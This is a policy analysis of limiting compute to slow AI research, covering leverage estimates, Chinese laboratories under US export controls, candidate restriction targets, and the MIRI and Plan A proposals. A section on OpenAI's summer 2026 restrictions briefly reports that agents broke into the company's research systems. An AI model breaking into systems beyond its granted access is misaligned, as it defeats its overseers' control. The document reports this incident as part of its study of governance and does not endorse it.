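Finally, the formula applies to research compute, but governments often control only a developer's total compute. Suppose a developer uses half its chips for research and half to serve customers, and a government takes away four-fifths of the chips. If the developer stopped serving customers and put every remaining chip into research, its research compute would fall from 50% of the original total to 20%. At λ = 0.78, this 2.5-fold cut would make progress about 2 times slower, compared with about 3.5 times slower if research compute had fallen fivefold.

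## Test the argument on Chinese laboratories under export controls

No government has yet capped a frontier developer's research compute, so nobody has tested these formulas directly. The closest test is the US effort to keep advanced AI chips out of China, which began in October 2022. Chinese laboratories have since kept releasing strong models with around a tenth of their American rivals' compute. Analysts disagree about whether this record shows that compute limits work or fail.

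### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, first blocked sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to China. The rules also covered the software and machinery for making such chips, according to *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Nvidia then designed two substitutes for China, the A800 and H800. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Nvidia cut the speed of the links between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. Arithmetic speed stayed roughly the same, so the policy did little to limit training compute in its first year.

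BIS also restricted the substitutes in October 2023. Nvidia's next design, the H20, had about 15% of the arithmetic speed of the contemporary H200, but enough memory bandwidth to serve models to users very well.

After that, policy changed direction several times. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, but in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. Sales of the H20 stopped in April 2025 when BIS required a licence, and BIS approved them again in August in return for 15% of the proceeds. BIS loosened the controls further in January 2026, when it agreed to consider H200 sales case by case (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026).

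By then the Chinese government had become an obstacle too. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first H200s arrived only in August. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong in November because Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to depend less on US technology, had withheld approval for large imports. Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

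Two days later a new US rule on remote access took effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of compute to Chinese companies. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Data centres already above it have 90 days to obtain a licence. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the rule also requires licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion.

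### The size of the compute gap

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips Chinese companies get by every route. It converts each chip into H100-equivalents by comparing its peak arithmetic speed with an H100's.

| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal foreign purchases | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
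| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total is about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers have sold. A colleague who worked backwards from the needs of Chinese models reached nearly the same number. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI alone was using 1.74 million at the end of 2025 and Anthropic more than a million. Together, these two American companies had about as much compute as all of China, where several large companies share the supply.

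Other counts give a smaller gap. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected 14.3 million AI chips in the United States and 4.6 million in China at the end of 2025, about three to one, but it counted an H20 the same as a much faster chip. Even estimates of legal sales differ. CSIS puts sales of A800s and H800s to China at 790,000, while ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, puts them at fewer than 240,000.

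Research depends on how much compute individual developers have. By Denain and Wu's figures, MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) each spent less than a twentieth as much on research compute in a year as OpenAI did in 2024. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 was more than ten times that of the two Chinese companies combined. Epoch lacks figures for the overall compute budgets of most other Chinese developers, and ByteDance and Alibaba are far richer than MiniMax or Z.ai. Export controls also don't explain all of the difference, since a start-up with a few hundred million dollars couldn't have bought as many chips as OpenAI even if the US had allowed it.

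### How far behind the models are

Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed the best American ones on the Epoch AI Capabilities Index by an average of 7 months, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot, scored 145 in November 2025, a level OpenAI's o3 had passed in April.

The evidence for 2026 is less direct. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. This is a rough proxy for the Chinese lag, since most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. The average gap was 8 points, which would be about seven months at the index's usual pace of 14 points a year. The same gap in capability amounts to fewer months when the frontier is moving faster.

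Other measures of the gap between American and Chinese models disagree more. *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (Caixin Global, 2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the top models from the two countries within 2.7% of each other. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) notes that in Moonshot's own benchmarks, Kimi K3, released in July, beat GPT‑5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 tests and Claude Fable 5 on 12. The US government's AI evaluators were less impressed by a DeepSeek model they tested in May. In a forum discussion of their report, *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, one reader concluded that DeepSeek had tuned its model to public benchmarks and that it did worse on private tests. The same reader pointed out that only the US government can run some of those tests.

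A gap of four to eight months seems right, with no clear trend. Tang Jie, who runs Zhipu AI, thinks it may be widening.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek said the model had narrower general knowledge than the leading proprietary models because it was trained with less compute. Neither statement indicates how much faster DeepSeek's research would have gone with more chips.

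### Why a steady gap is hard to interpret

If Chinese models stay seven months behind American ones, they are improving at the same rate, so a naive reading of the Chinese case implies a leverage of zero.

Jones's equation predicts a steady gap even when compute matters a great deal, so a steady gap does not show that compute matters little. Suppose two developers increase their compute at the same rate, but one always has a tenth as much as the other. In the long run their software also improves at the same rate, and the developer with less compute stays behind by a fixed distance that depends on the size of its shortage.

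A rough calculation gives the size of gap to expect. It is original to this analysis and uses three earlier estimates: two-thirds of the weight on compute, Ho and Whitfill's λ/β of 0.96 for OpenAI, and frontier progress equivalent to a ninefold increase in compute each year. If both developers have equally good researchers, a tenfold shortage of experiment compute leaves the poorer one with software that is less efficient by a factor of

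10^(0.67 × 0.96) ≈ 4.4.

Its training runs are also a tenth the size, which makes the total handicap 44-fold. That is equivalent to about 21 months of growth at ninefold a year.

The observed lag of seven months corresponds to a handicap of only about 3.6-fold, so Chinese developers have somehow made up a factor of 12. This estimate could easily be off by a factor of two or three. It assumes that the shortage has lasted long enough to have its full effect, but there was hardly a shortage in the first year of controls. Even so, a factor of 12 is large, and the disagreement over export controls is mostly about where it came from.

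### The case that scarcity bred efficiency

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (April 2026) argues that controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, partly because of smuggling but more because better algorithms let developers advance without the best hardware. Its main example is DeepSeek, which released a competitive model far more cheaply than its American rivals by managing memory better and using synthetic data. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that chip scarcity probably encouraged many of the Chinese innovations now in wide use, such as DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs.

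This has a plausible explanation. Epoch AI notes that a laboratory short of compute has more reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of it, while one about to start an enormous training run would rather use a method it trusts.

Progress at nearly fixed training compute offers some support for the argument. In Epoch's data, DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, used 4.0 × 10²⁴ operations in training, and Kimi K2 Thinking, from November, used 4.2 × 10²⁴. The later model scores almost 6 points higher on the capabilities index, a gain of about 7 points a year, or half the pace of the frontier. Chinese software clearly kept improving, but the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the two companies' own research. Both may also have had more compute for experiments by the end of the year.

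DeepSeek's success in 2025 is weaker evidence about research under a real compute shortage than its fame suggests. It used H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first export rules and which were nearly as good for training as the chips they replaced, so its success is better evidence of the gap in those rules. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek's R1 used about a tenth as much compute as its speculative guess for OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, but o1 had already shown everyone that the approach worked.

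A cheap model also doesn't show that the shortage of chips didn't hold DeepSeek back. We would need to know what its researchers could have done with ten times the chips, and Chatham House doesn't try to estimate that. The article accepts that controls limit the compute available to Chinese companies, but objects to relying only on restricting chip sales. The alternatives it recommends include compute thresholds and checks on who uses cloud data centres.

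### The case that the shortage will matter more

CSIS argues that in the near term China can combine smuggled, modified and domestically made chips into clusters as large as any in the United States, because a single laboratory needs only a fraction of the national supply. When CSIS made its projections, the largest American training cluster had about 100,000 chips. If a frontier model needs millions of chips by 2030, CSIS argues, these sources will no longer be enough.

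The argument depends on training runs continuing to grow at that rate. It covers only the size of the largest run and leaves out experiments, which use most of a developer's research compute.

According to Epoch, a developer with less compute runs fewer experiments, trains smaller models and serves fewer users. Epoch also notes that many of the most important advances, including scaling laws and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of compute. That fits the view that discovery needs chips, but those companies also paid more and attracted many of the best researchers. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for prices.

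Epoch attributes the steady gap in capability to the ratio of American to Chinese compute, which probably hasn't changed much. It thinks the ratio is unlikely to shrink much in the next two or three years, and could grow as American companies finish data centres with millions of chips. Epoch also thinks automation could widen the capability gap even if the compute ratio stays the same, because developers with more chips can run more copies of the best AI researchers. In April 2026 it judged this effect to be "maybe noticeable but not game-changing".

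### Copied methods and borrowed outputs

A follower can use methods that others discovered. Researchers change jobs and talk, companies publish papers, and competitors can learn where to look just from seeing that something works. An academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of o1, some with several times less training compute.

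Copying has limits. Even a laboratory that understood a new method at once would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. Information also flows from China to the United States, since American companies can read DeepSeek's papers.

In the calculation above, perfect and immediate copying would remove the 4.4-fold software handicap and leave only the tenfold difference in training runs. The expected gap would fall from 21 months to about 13. Copying therefore makes chips look less important in China than they would under a cap on every developer, which would leave no unrestricted leader to copy.

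Training on a rival's outputs, often loosely called distillation, is more useful to a follower. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers. The method needs little data. About 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning to smaller models, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. One of the smaller models, with 32 billion parameters, scored 94.3% on a mathematics benchmark, against R1's 97.3%, and 62.1% on graduate-level science questions, against R1's 71.5%. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 33.8% on the science questions.

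Epoch tentatively guesses that distillation makes a developer several times more efficient, but less than ten times. If it triples efficiency, perfect copying and distillation together reduce the expected gap to between six and seven months, almost exactly the observed gap. So a special burst of invention under scarcity isn't needed to explain the Chinese record. One may still have occurred, since real copying is slower than this, but we can't conclude from DeepSeek's efficiency alone that labour has replaced compute.

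Distillation may also make public benchmark scores understate the true gap, because models trained on a stronger model's answers tend to do better on benchmarks that resemble those answers than on everything else. The leader can cut off the supply of answers by keeping its best models to itself, which would leave a follower more dependent on its own chips.

### Chips that the controls missed

Smuggling and renting make the real compute shortage smaller than the rules imply. If the gap between developers is fivefold instead of tenfold, the expected lag without copying drops from 21 months to 14, which leaves a smaller difference between the expected and observed lag to attribute to efficiency. The observed delay would also come from a smaller cut in compute, so the leverage per chip actually lost would be higher.

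Smuggling estimates change as new court cases emerge. ChinaTalk's central estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000 after news of a single plot involving executives of the server maker Supermicro. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis now says more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At OpenAI's ratio of chips to power, that would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, three times ChinaTalk's central estimate of the total number of smuggled chips.

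The amount of compute that Chinese companies rent is even less certain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates it at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. At the top of that range, Chinese companies would hardly be short of compute, and we could learn nothing about scarcity from their case. ChinaTalk doubts that they can use distant data centres for large training runs, because of connection delays. However, eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China* cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their Qwen and Doubao models in Southeast Asia.

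The November rule might settle some of this. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, so Chinese developers could lose a large part of their supply of compute in a few weeks. If the capability gap hasn't widened a year later, either the rented chips mattered little for research or the developers found replacements.

Chinese-made chips, by contrast, are less useful than their advertised speed suggests. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100-equivalents, and outsiders haven't confirmed that its chips perform as advertised. Developers also have to rewrite software built for Nvidia's chips before they can run it on Chinese ones. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia, and Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese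 AI job postings* reaches the same conclusion from what the companies look for in new staff. These companies are therefore shorter of usable compute than a count of chips suggests. In the long run, domestic production would weaken the controls, and the controls give China a reason to expand it.

Beijing's own restrictions also keep chips from Chinese laboratories, including H200s in Hong Kong that would add about a fifth to China's compute. The absence of these chips still shows how research fares with less compute, but it isn't an effect of US policy.

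### From a follower to a leader

The Chinese case gives a rough idea of how much leverage compute provides when human researchers have about a tenth of the leader's compute and can learn from the leader's work. Despite the shortage, Chinese laboratories have stayed four to eight months behind. The gap would presumably have been smaller without US controls, but nobody knows by how much, so even this case doesn't give a reliable estimate of leverage. A few months may be worth having for a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival, but such a lead is little evidence of whether the government could slow progress at the frontier.

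A leader under a compute cap would have nobody to copy and no stronger model to distill. Chinese developers made up for a factor of 12, but the leader could count only on whatever part of that came from those developers' own ingenuity. Automating research would make the leader's position worse. If the researchers are human and compute has two-thirds of the weight in research effort, a laboratory with a tenth of the chips keeps about 22% of its research effort. If AI systems do all the research, it keeps 10%, because it loses nine-tenths of its researchers as well as nine-tenths of its experiments.

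These differences suggest that capping a leading developer's compute would have more effect than export controls have had on China. The main reason for doubt is that a leading developer may be able to run far more AI researchers than it can use, and could then lose many of them before its work slowed. We can't test this on Chinese laboratories, because they have never had such a surplus.

Chinese laboratories may soon provide a partial test of the argument. If automation favours developers with more chips, as Epoch suggests it could, the capability gap between American and Chinese developers should widen as American companies automate their research, even if the compute ratio stays the same. The open-weight models of 2026 don't show this yet, but comparisons of released models leave out whatever American companies are running internally.

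## Choose what a restriction should limit

US export controls don't restrict the developers closest to automating AI research, because those developers are American and buy their chips at home. According to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), a proposal for an international AI partnership, the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute. Some chips that Nvidia can't sell in China may end up in American data centres, since American developers are short of chips too. A government that wants to slow frontier research has to choose a restriction that applies to companies with large stocks of chips.

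### Five possible targets

| Target | Research input it restricts | Speed | Who has to comply | How a developer would adapt | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chip sales | Growth in all research compute | Months to years | Chipmakers and buyers | Move chips from customers to research, or rent from others | Research compute keeps growing without purchases |
| Access to installed chips | Experiments, AI researchers and final runs | Days | Data-centre owners and their tenants | Drop customers first, or use data centres the rule doesn't cover | Customer service shrinks but research doesn't |
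| Size of a single training run | Final runs and the largest trials | From the next large run | Developers of frontier models | Run more small trials and improve existing models | Models keep improving while runs stay just under the limit |
| Total research compute | Experiments, AI researchers and final runs | Days to weeks | Developers with large research programmes | Label research as customer service | Compute recorded as customer service grows faster than sales |
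| Research inference alone | AI researchers | Days | Developers that use research agents | Give the freed chips to experiments, or make agents cheaper to run | Agents do more research under the same cap |

A limit on chip sales is the easiest to enforce because so few companies make the chips, but it leaves developers with all the chips they already have. In the forecast by Whitfill and colleagues, slower growth in compute mostly delayed milestones that were still years away. A government worried about the next twelve months would need a restriction that takes effect faster.

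Switching off installed chips is faster and affects every kind of research, but the developer still decides which work to drop. If it uses half its chips to serve customers, it could cut that work first, so a government might have to switch off half the developer's chips before research lost any.

A limit on the size of a training run affects much less of the research. A developer with 100,000 H100s running at half their peak speed can perform about 4 × 10²⁴ operations a day. If no run may exceed 10²⁴ operations, it could still complete four runs of that size every day, or about 400 runs of 10²² operations. It couldn't get the full benefit of algorithms that work best at large scale, but it would have plenty of compute for trials and for its agents.

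A cap on research inference alone has a similar gap. Consider a fully automated developer that splits 100 units of research compute equally between AI researchers and experiments. If a rule cuts research inference fivefold, to 10 units, the developer can move the other 40 to experiments. Research effort then falls by 40%, assuming that labour and experiments have equal weights and σ is 1. With the parallelisation exponent λ at 0.78, progress slows by a factor of 1.5, compared with 3.5 if all research compute is cut fivefold. The cap would also weaken as each AI researcher came to need less compute.

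Total research compute is the best target for a cap meant to slow automated research, because a developer gains nothing under the cap by moving chips from agents to experiments or training runs. Such a cap also doesn't restrict the chips that serve customers. Larsen and Dean propose one and roughly estimate that it would delay progress by a year. However, it gives the developer a strong reason to describe research as something else.

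### A sales freeze with half the chips serving customers

Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses 50 for customers and 50 for research. Without any restriction, its compute would grow 3.7-fold a year, as OpenAI's did between 2022 and 2025, and the split would stay the same. A government then stops all sales of new chips. The table shows the developer's research compute under three assumptions.

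| Time since the freeze | No freeze | Freeze, with the same split | Freeze, with all chips moved to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 6 months | 96 | 50 | 100 |
| 12 months | 185 | 50 | 100 |
| 24 months | 685 | 50 | 100 |

By moving all its chips to research, the developer would have more research compute for the first six months than it would without the freeze. The total it had used since the freeze began would stay higher for almost a year, and only after that would the freeze reduce its research overall.

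The later effect is large. If research is fully automated and λ is 0.78, the pace at the same level of software would be 1.6 times slower after one year than without the freeze, and 4.5 times slower after two. If the developer had left half its chips with customers, the figures would be 2.8 and 7.7.

Few companies would give up all their customers. The developer needs revenue for salaries, electricity and rented chips, and it may have contracts to honour. If it kept 20 units for its best-paying customers, research would get 80 units, enough to make up for about four months of lost growth.

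A freeze would change the value of those customers in two ways. Revenue becomes less useful when it can't buy new chips, which favours using compute for research. But a fixed supply of chips also lets the company charge more for access to its models, which favours serving customers. The balance probably depends on how close the company thinks it is to a breakthrough. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from 2025, predicted that leading developers would shift compute from outside customers to running AI researchers even without a freeze. As a prediction of companies' choices, it is weak evidence of what they would do under a restriction.

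A rich developer could also get round a freeze on new chip sales by renting or buying other companies' chips. In the same forecast, the leading company's compute grows 40-fold by December 2027, about tenfold because the world's stock grows and about fourfold because the company uses a larger share of it. The freeze would prevent the first increase, but not necessarily the second. A government would have to control resale and rental too, and either limit the share of its chips that each developer uses for research or accept that the freeze would do little for months. Rising prices and tighter usage limits for customers would be early signs that chips were being moved away from serving them.

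### What happened to OpenAI's chips

OpenAI's restrictions on its own work in the summer of 2026 show how easily chips move between research uses. On 20 July the company stopped the container service its training ran on because it had discovered that agents had broken into its research systems. OpenAI reported in September that it had then restored the service with much tighter restrictions and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. Most of the runs on Astra-class models before 7 August were tests of the new safeguards, so even the remaining compute overstates how much ordinary research continued.

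On 7 August, preliminary evidence suggested that the Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, so OpenAI required researchers to run it in more secure environments. Over the following week, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the GPUs in the analysis, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

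Researchers could avoid the August restriction by choosing another model, but not the July one, because OpenAI had shut down a service that training depended on. A regulator who restricts one model or class of models should expect most of the chips to go to other research.

The figures don't measure how much research slowed. Experiments on older models may have been worth much less than the ones they replaced, in which case the August restriction had a larger effect than the chip counts suggest. All the chips in the analysis were used for reinforcement learning both before and after the change, so the episode isn't evidence that a company would divert chips from serving customers.

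The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* points out that this restriction applied inside a company that wanted it to work. A company that opposed a government's rule would probably look harder for ways around it. On the day OpenAI published the figures, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

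### What the published proposals would limit

The most detailed thresholds are in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from MIRI's governance team. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
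|---|---|
| Training run above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only in a monitored facility |

The ban would cover models well below today's frontier. DeepSeek-R1 used about four times the limit on training compute, and a frontier run of 10²⁶ operations would use a hundred times the limit. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to give written approval on site for a run in the monitored range.

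An unmonitored cluster of sixteen H100s, running at half its peak speed, would reach 10²² operations in about two weeks, 10²³ in five months and 10²⁴ in four years. The cluster limit therefore makes a banned training run from scratch far too slow, but a cluster's owner could still give an existing open-weight model a banned amount of further training in less than half a year.

Scher and colleagues would combine training limits with chip tracking and a ban on research aimed at superintelligence. They would track new chips and locate existing ones because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the total. They would ban the research because better algorithms would otherwise keep shrinking the clusters that need monitoring, until ordinary consumer computers became dangerous. Training runs in the monitored range could use only methods on an approved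 list. The coalition's technical head could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but after thirty days the change would need American and Chinese consent.

The draft lets people run existing models for most purposes, and this part is now out of date. Scher and colleagues wrote that once a model can substantially automate AI development, governments have to control inference as well as training, which would be more invasive. They hoped to halt development before that point. Claude now completes about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development under only high-level supervision, so a government that adopted the thresholds today would probably also need to limit inference used for research, unless its research ban worked very well.

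The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, recommends a policy called Plan A in its scenario *AI 2040*. In the scenario, American and Chinese action under Plan A delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (9 July 2026) describes the aim as slowing superintelligence so that the world is ready when it comes.

Plan A would begin with the two governments jointly controlling the supply of new chips and locating about 98.5% of existing ones, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026) by Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the plan. They would then move the chips to licensed data centres that each side could inspect. The planners estimate that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

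The governments, however, would limit how capable new models may become. They would raise a shared ceiling at the same rate in both countries, then pause in the mid-2030s with AI systems at about the level of the best human experts. In a second essay, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander lists the duties this would put on industry. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, and owners would need permission to resell chips. Data centres that train models would publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs. Eventually, software on the chips would let either government halt computation on them at any time.

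Plan A therefore controls both chip sales and installed chips, which would close the gap that a sales freeze alone would leave. It is much less specific about who decides when to raise the ceiling. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan details how to make compute visible to governments but includes no procedures for making decisions.

Chan and colleagues propose that governments work with data-centre operators and AI companies now to develop the option to pause specific AI research workloads. They also propose that governments prepare a limit on how much capabilities may increase in a given period. They don't suggest a number for either tool.

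Pausing a workload is quick and would leave customers' services running. But after OpenAI's experience in August, we should expect a developer to give the paused chips to other research unless the order also covers that. A limit on capability growth avoids this problem because it applies however the developer uses its chips. However, a regulator can measure a model's capabilities only after the developer has at least partly trained it, and by then the model may already be helping with research.

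### Telling research from other use

A freeze on all chip sales, or a cut in all installed chips, works without anyone knowing what the chips are doing. Every narrower limit requires inspectors to tell research use from other use. They have to distinguish training from running a model to enforce a cap on the size of training runs, and research from serving customers to enforce a cap on research compute.

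A cap on research inference is the hardest to enforce, because an agent that improves its own company's training code looks much like an agent that writes software for a customer. A developer could also buy agents' work from another company, which would truthfully record it as customer service.

Some uses are hard to classify even with full access. Generating attempts for reinforcement learning looks like running a model but should count as training. According to The Next Web, OpenAI uses an extra 20% of compute for safety monitoring. If that counted towards a research cap, the company could do more research by monitoring less, so a regulator would want to exempt monitoring. But with each exemption, the developer could mislabel ordinary research as the exempt use.

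Governments can't yet check these distinctions reliably. IFP recommends that a public–private consortium coordinate building a fully verifiable data centre, and Alexander reports that Plan A's monitoring technology would take a year or two to prepare. Until governments can check, a narrow limit would depend heavily on what companies report. Chan and colleagues propose that companies report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI researchers, figures a regulator needs even to set a sensible cap.

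### Objections to limiting compute

The most obvious drawback of slowing an intelligence explosion is that people would wait longer for things they want. Chan and colleagues think an explosion could bring medical cures and other technologies forward by years or decades. Alexander replies that a careful path would still be very fast by ordinary standards, with a cure for cancer by 2035. That depends on the plan producing AI systems as good as the best human experts by the mid-2030s, which nobody can promise.

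What people lose from a restriction depends on what it limits. A cap on research compute leaves existing models available and may even free chips for customers, so people lose only later improvements. A sales freeze also makes current services scarcer. This gives a government that accepts some delay another reason to prefer a cap on research, if it can enforce one.

Chan and colleagues also warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow research at every company except one it favours. The policy essay *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* similarly says that any proposal should avoid creating a regulator likely to concentrate power in a few companies. The danger is plausible because the US government has already used its powers against a single product. Alexander recalls that it temporarily banned Claude Fable over fears of hacking and terrorism, then allowed it back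 after Anthropic promised extra safeguards.

Supporters of limits answer that the current race concentrates power too. Scher and colleagues expect that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. Plan A would make companies publish their algorithms and would hold every company to the same ceiling. Its planners predict that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute. But Alexander himself worries that a government might adopt the parts of the plan that concentrate power without the parts that spread it.

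These replies show that doing nothing is also risky, but not that any particular rule is safe. A public cap that applies the same number to every developer is harder to abuse than a power to pause whichever workloads an official chooses. But a uniform cap can still favour some developers over others. If the cap is a fixed amount of compute, it restricts the largest developer most, and if it is a percentage of each developer's chips, it preserves the leader's advantage.

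Limiting chips might also push researchers towards methods that need fewer of them. A commenter on a forum copy of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* fears that someone will publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, after which controlling large data centres would hardly matter. The commenter would restrict the publication of AI research, which Plan A would make public. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, replied that restricting what researchers may say would have some benefits but would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

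Scarcity may have encouraged some of the efficient methods that Chinese laboratories developed under export controls. A limit on research compute would also push researchers to look for efficient methods, but it would leave them with fewer experiments and fewer automated researchers. A limit on the size of training runs would give them the same reason to look, while leaving almost all their compute available for the search. The objection that restrictions encourage efficiency is therefore much stronger against training-run thresholds, and this explains why Scher and colleagues add a research ban to theirs.

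The last objection is that chips accumulate while a limit is in force, so progress jumps when it ends. A developer can use the extra chips to serve customers until then. Suppose a government holds research compute constant for two years while the developer's total stock grows 3.7-fold a year. When the limit ends, the developer could raise its research compute almost 14-fold at once by returning to its original split between research and other uses. With research fully automated and λ at 0.78, progress would become nearly eight times faster.

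A government can avoid the jump by raising the cap in steps. If it doubled the cap every six months, the same 14-fold increase would take almost two years. Plan A's rising ceiling works similarly, but only as long as the agreement lasts. Alexander notes that the Iran nuclear deal barely survived two years and that the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in 2026. If an AI agreement collapsed, every developer could use its full stock immediately.

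The size of that stock depends on whether the government also limited sales. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that broke the agreement could move quickly if it had kept its existing chips, but might need a decade or more if it had to rebuild its chip industry. Another commenter, who worked on the scenario for months, would rely mainly on a tight supply of chips and let research on algorithms continue, and guesses that this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Slower sales would leave fewer chips to redirect if the agreement failed, but customers would have less compute in the meantime.
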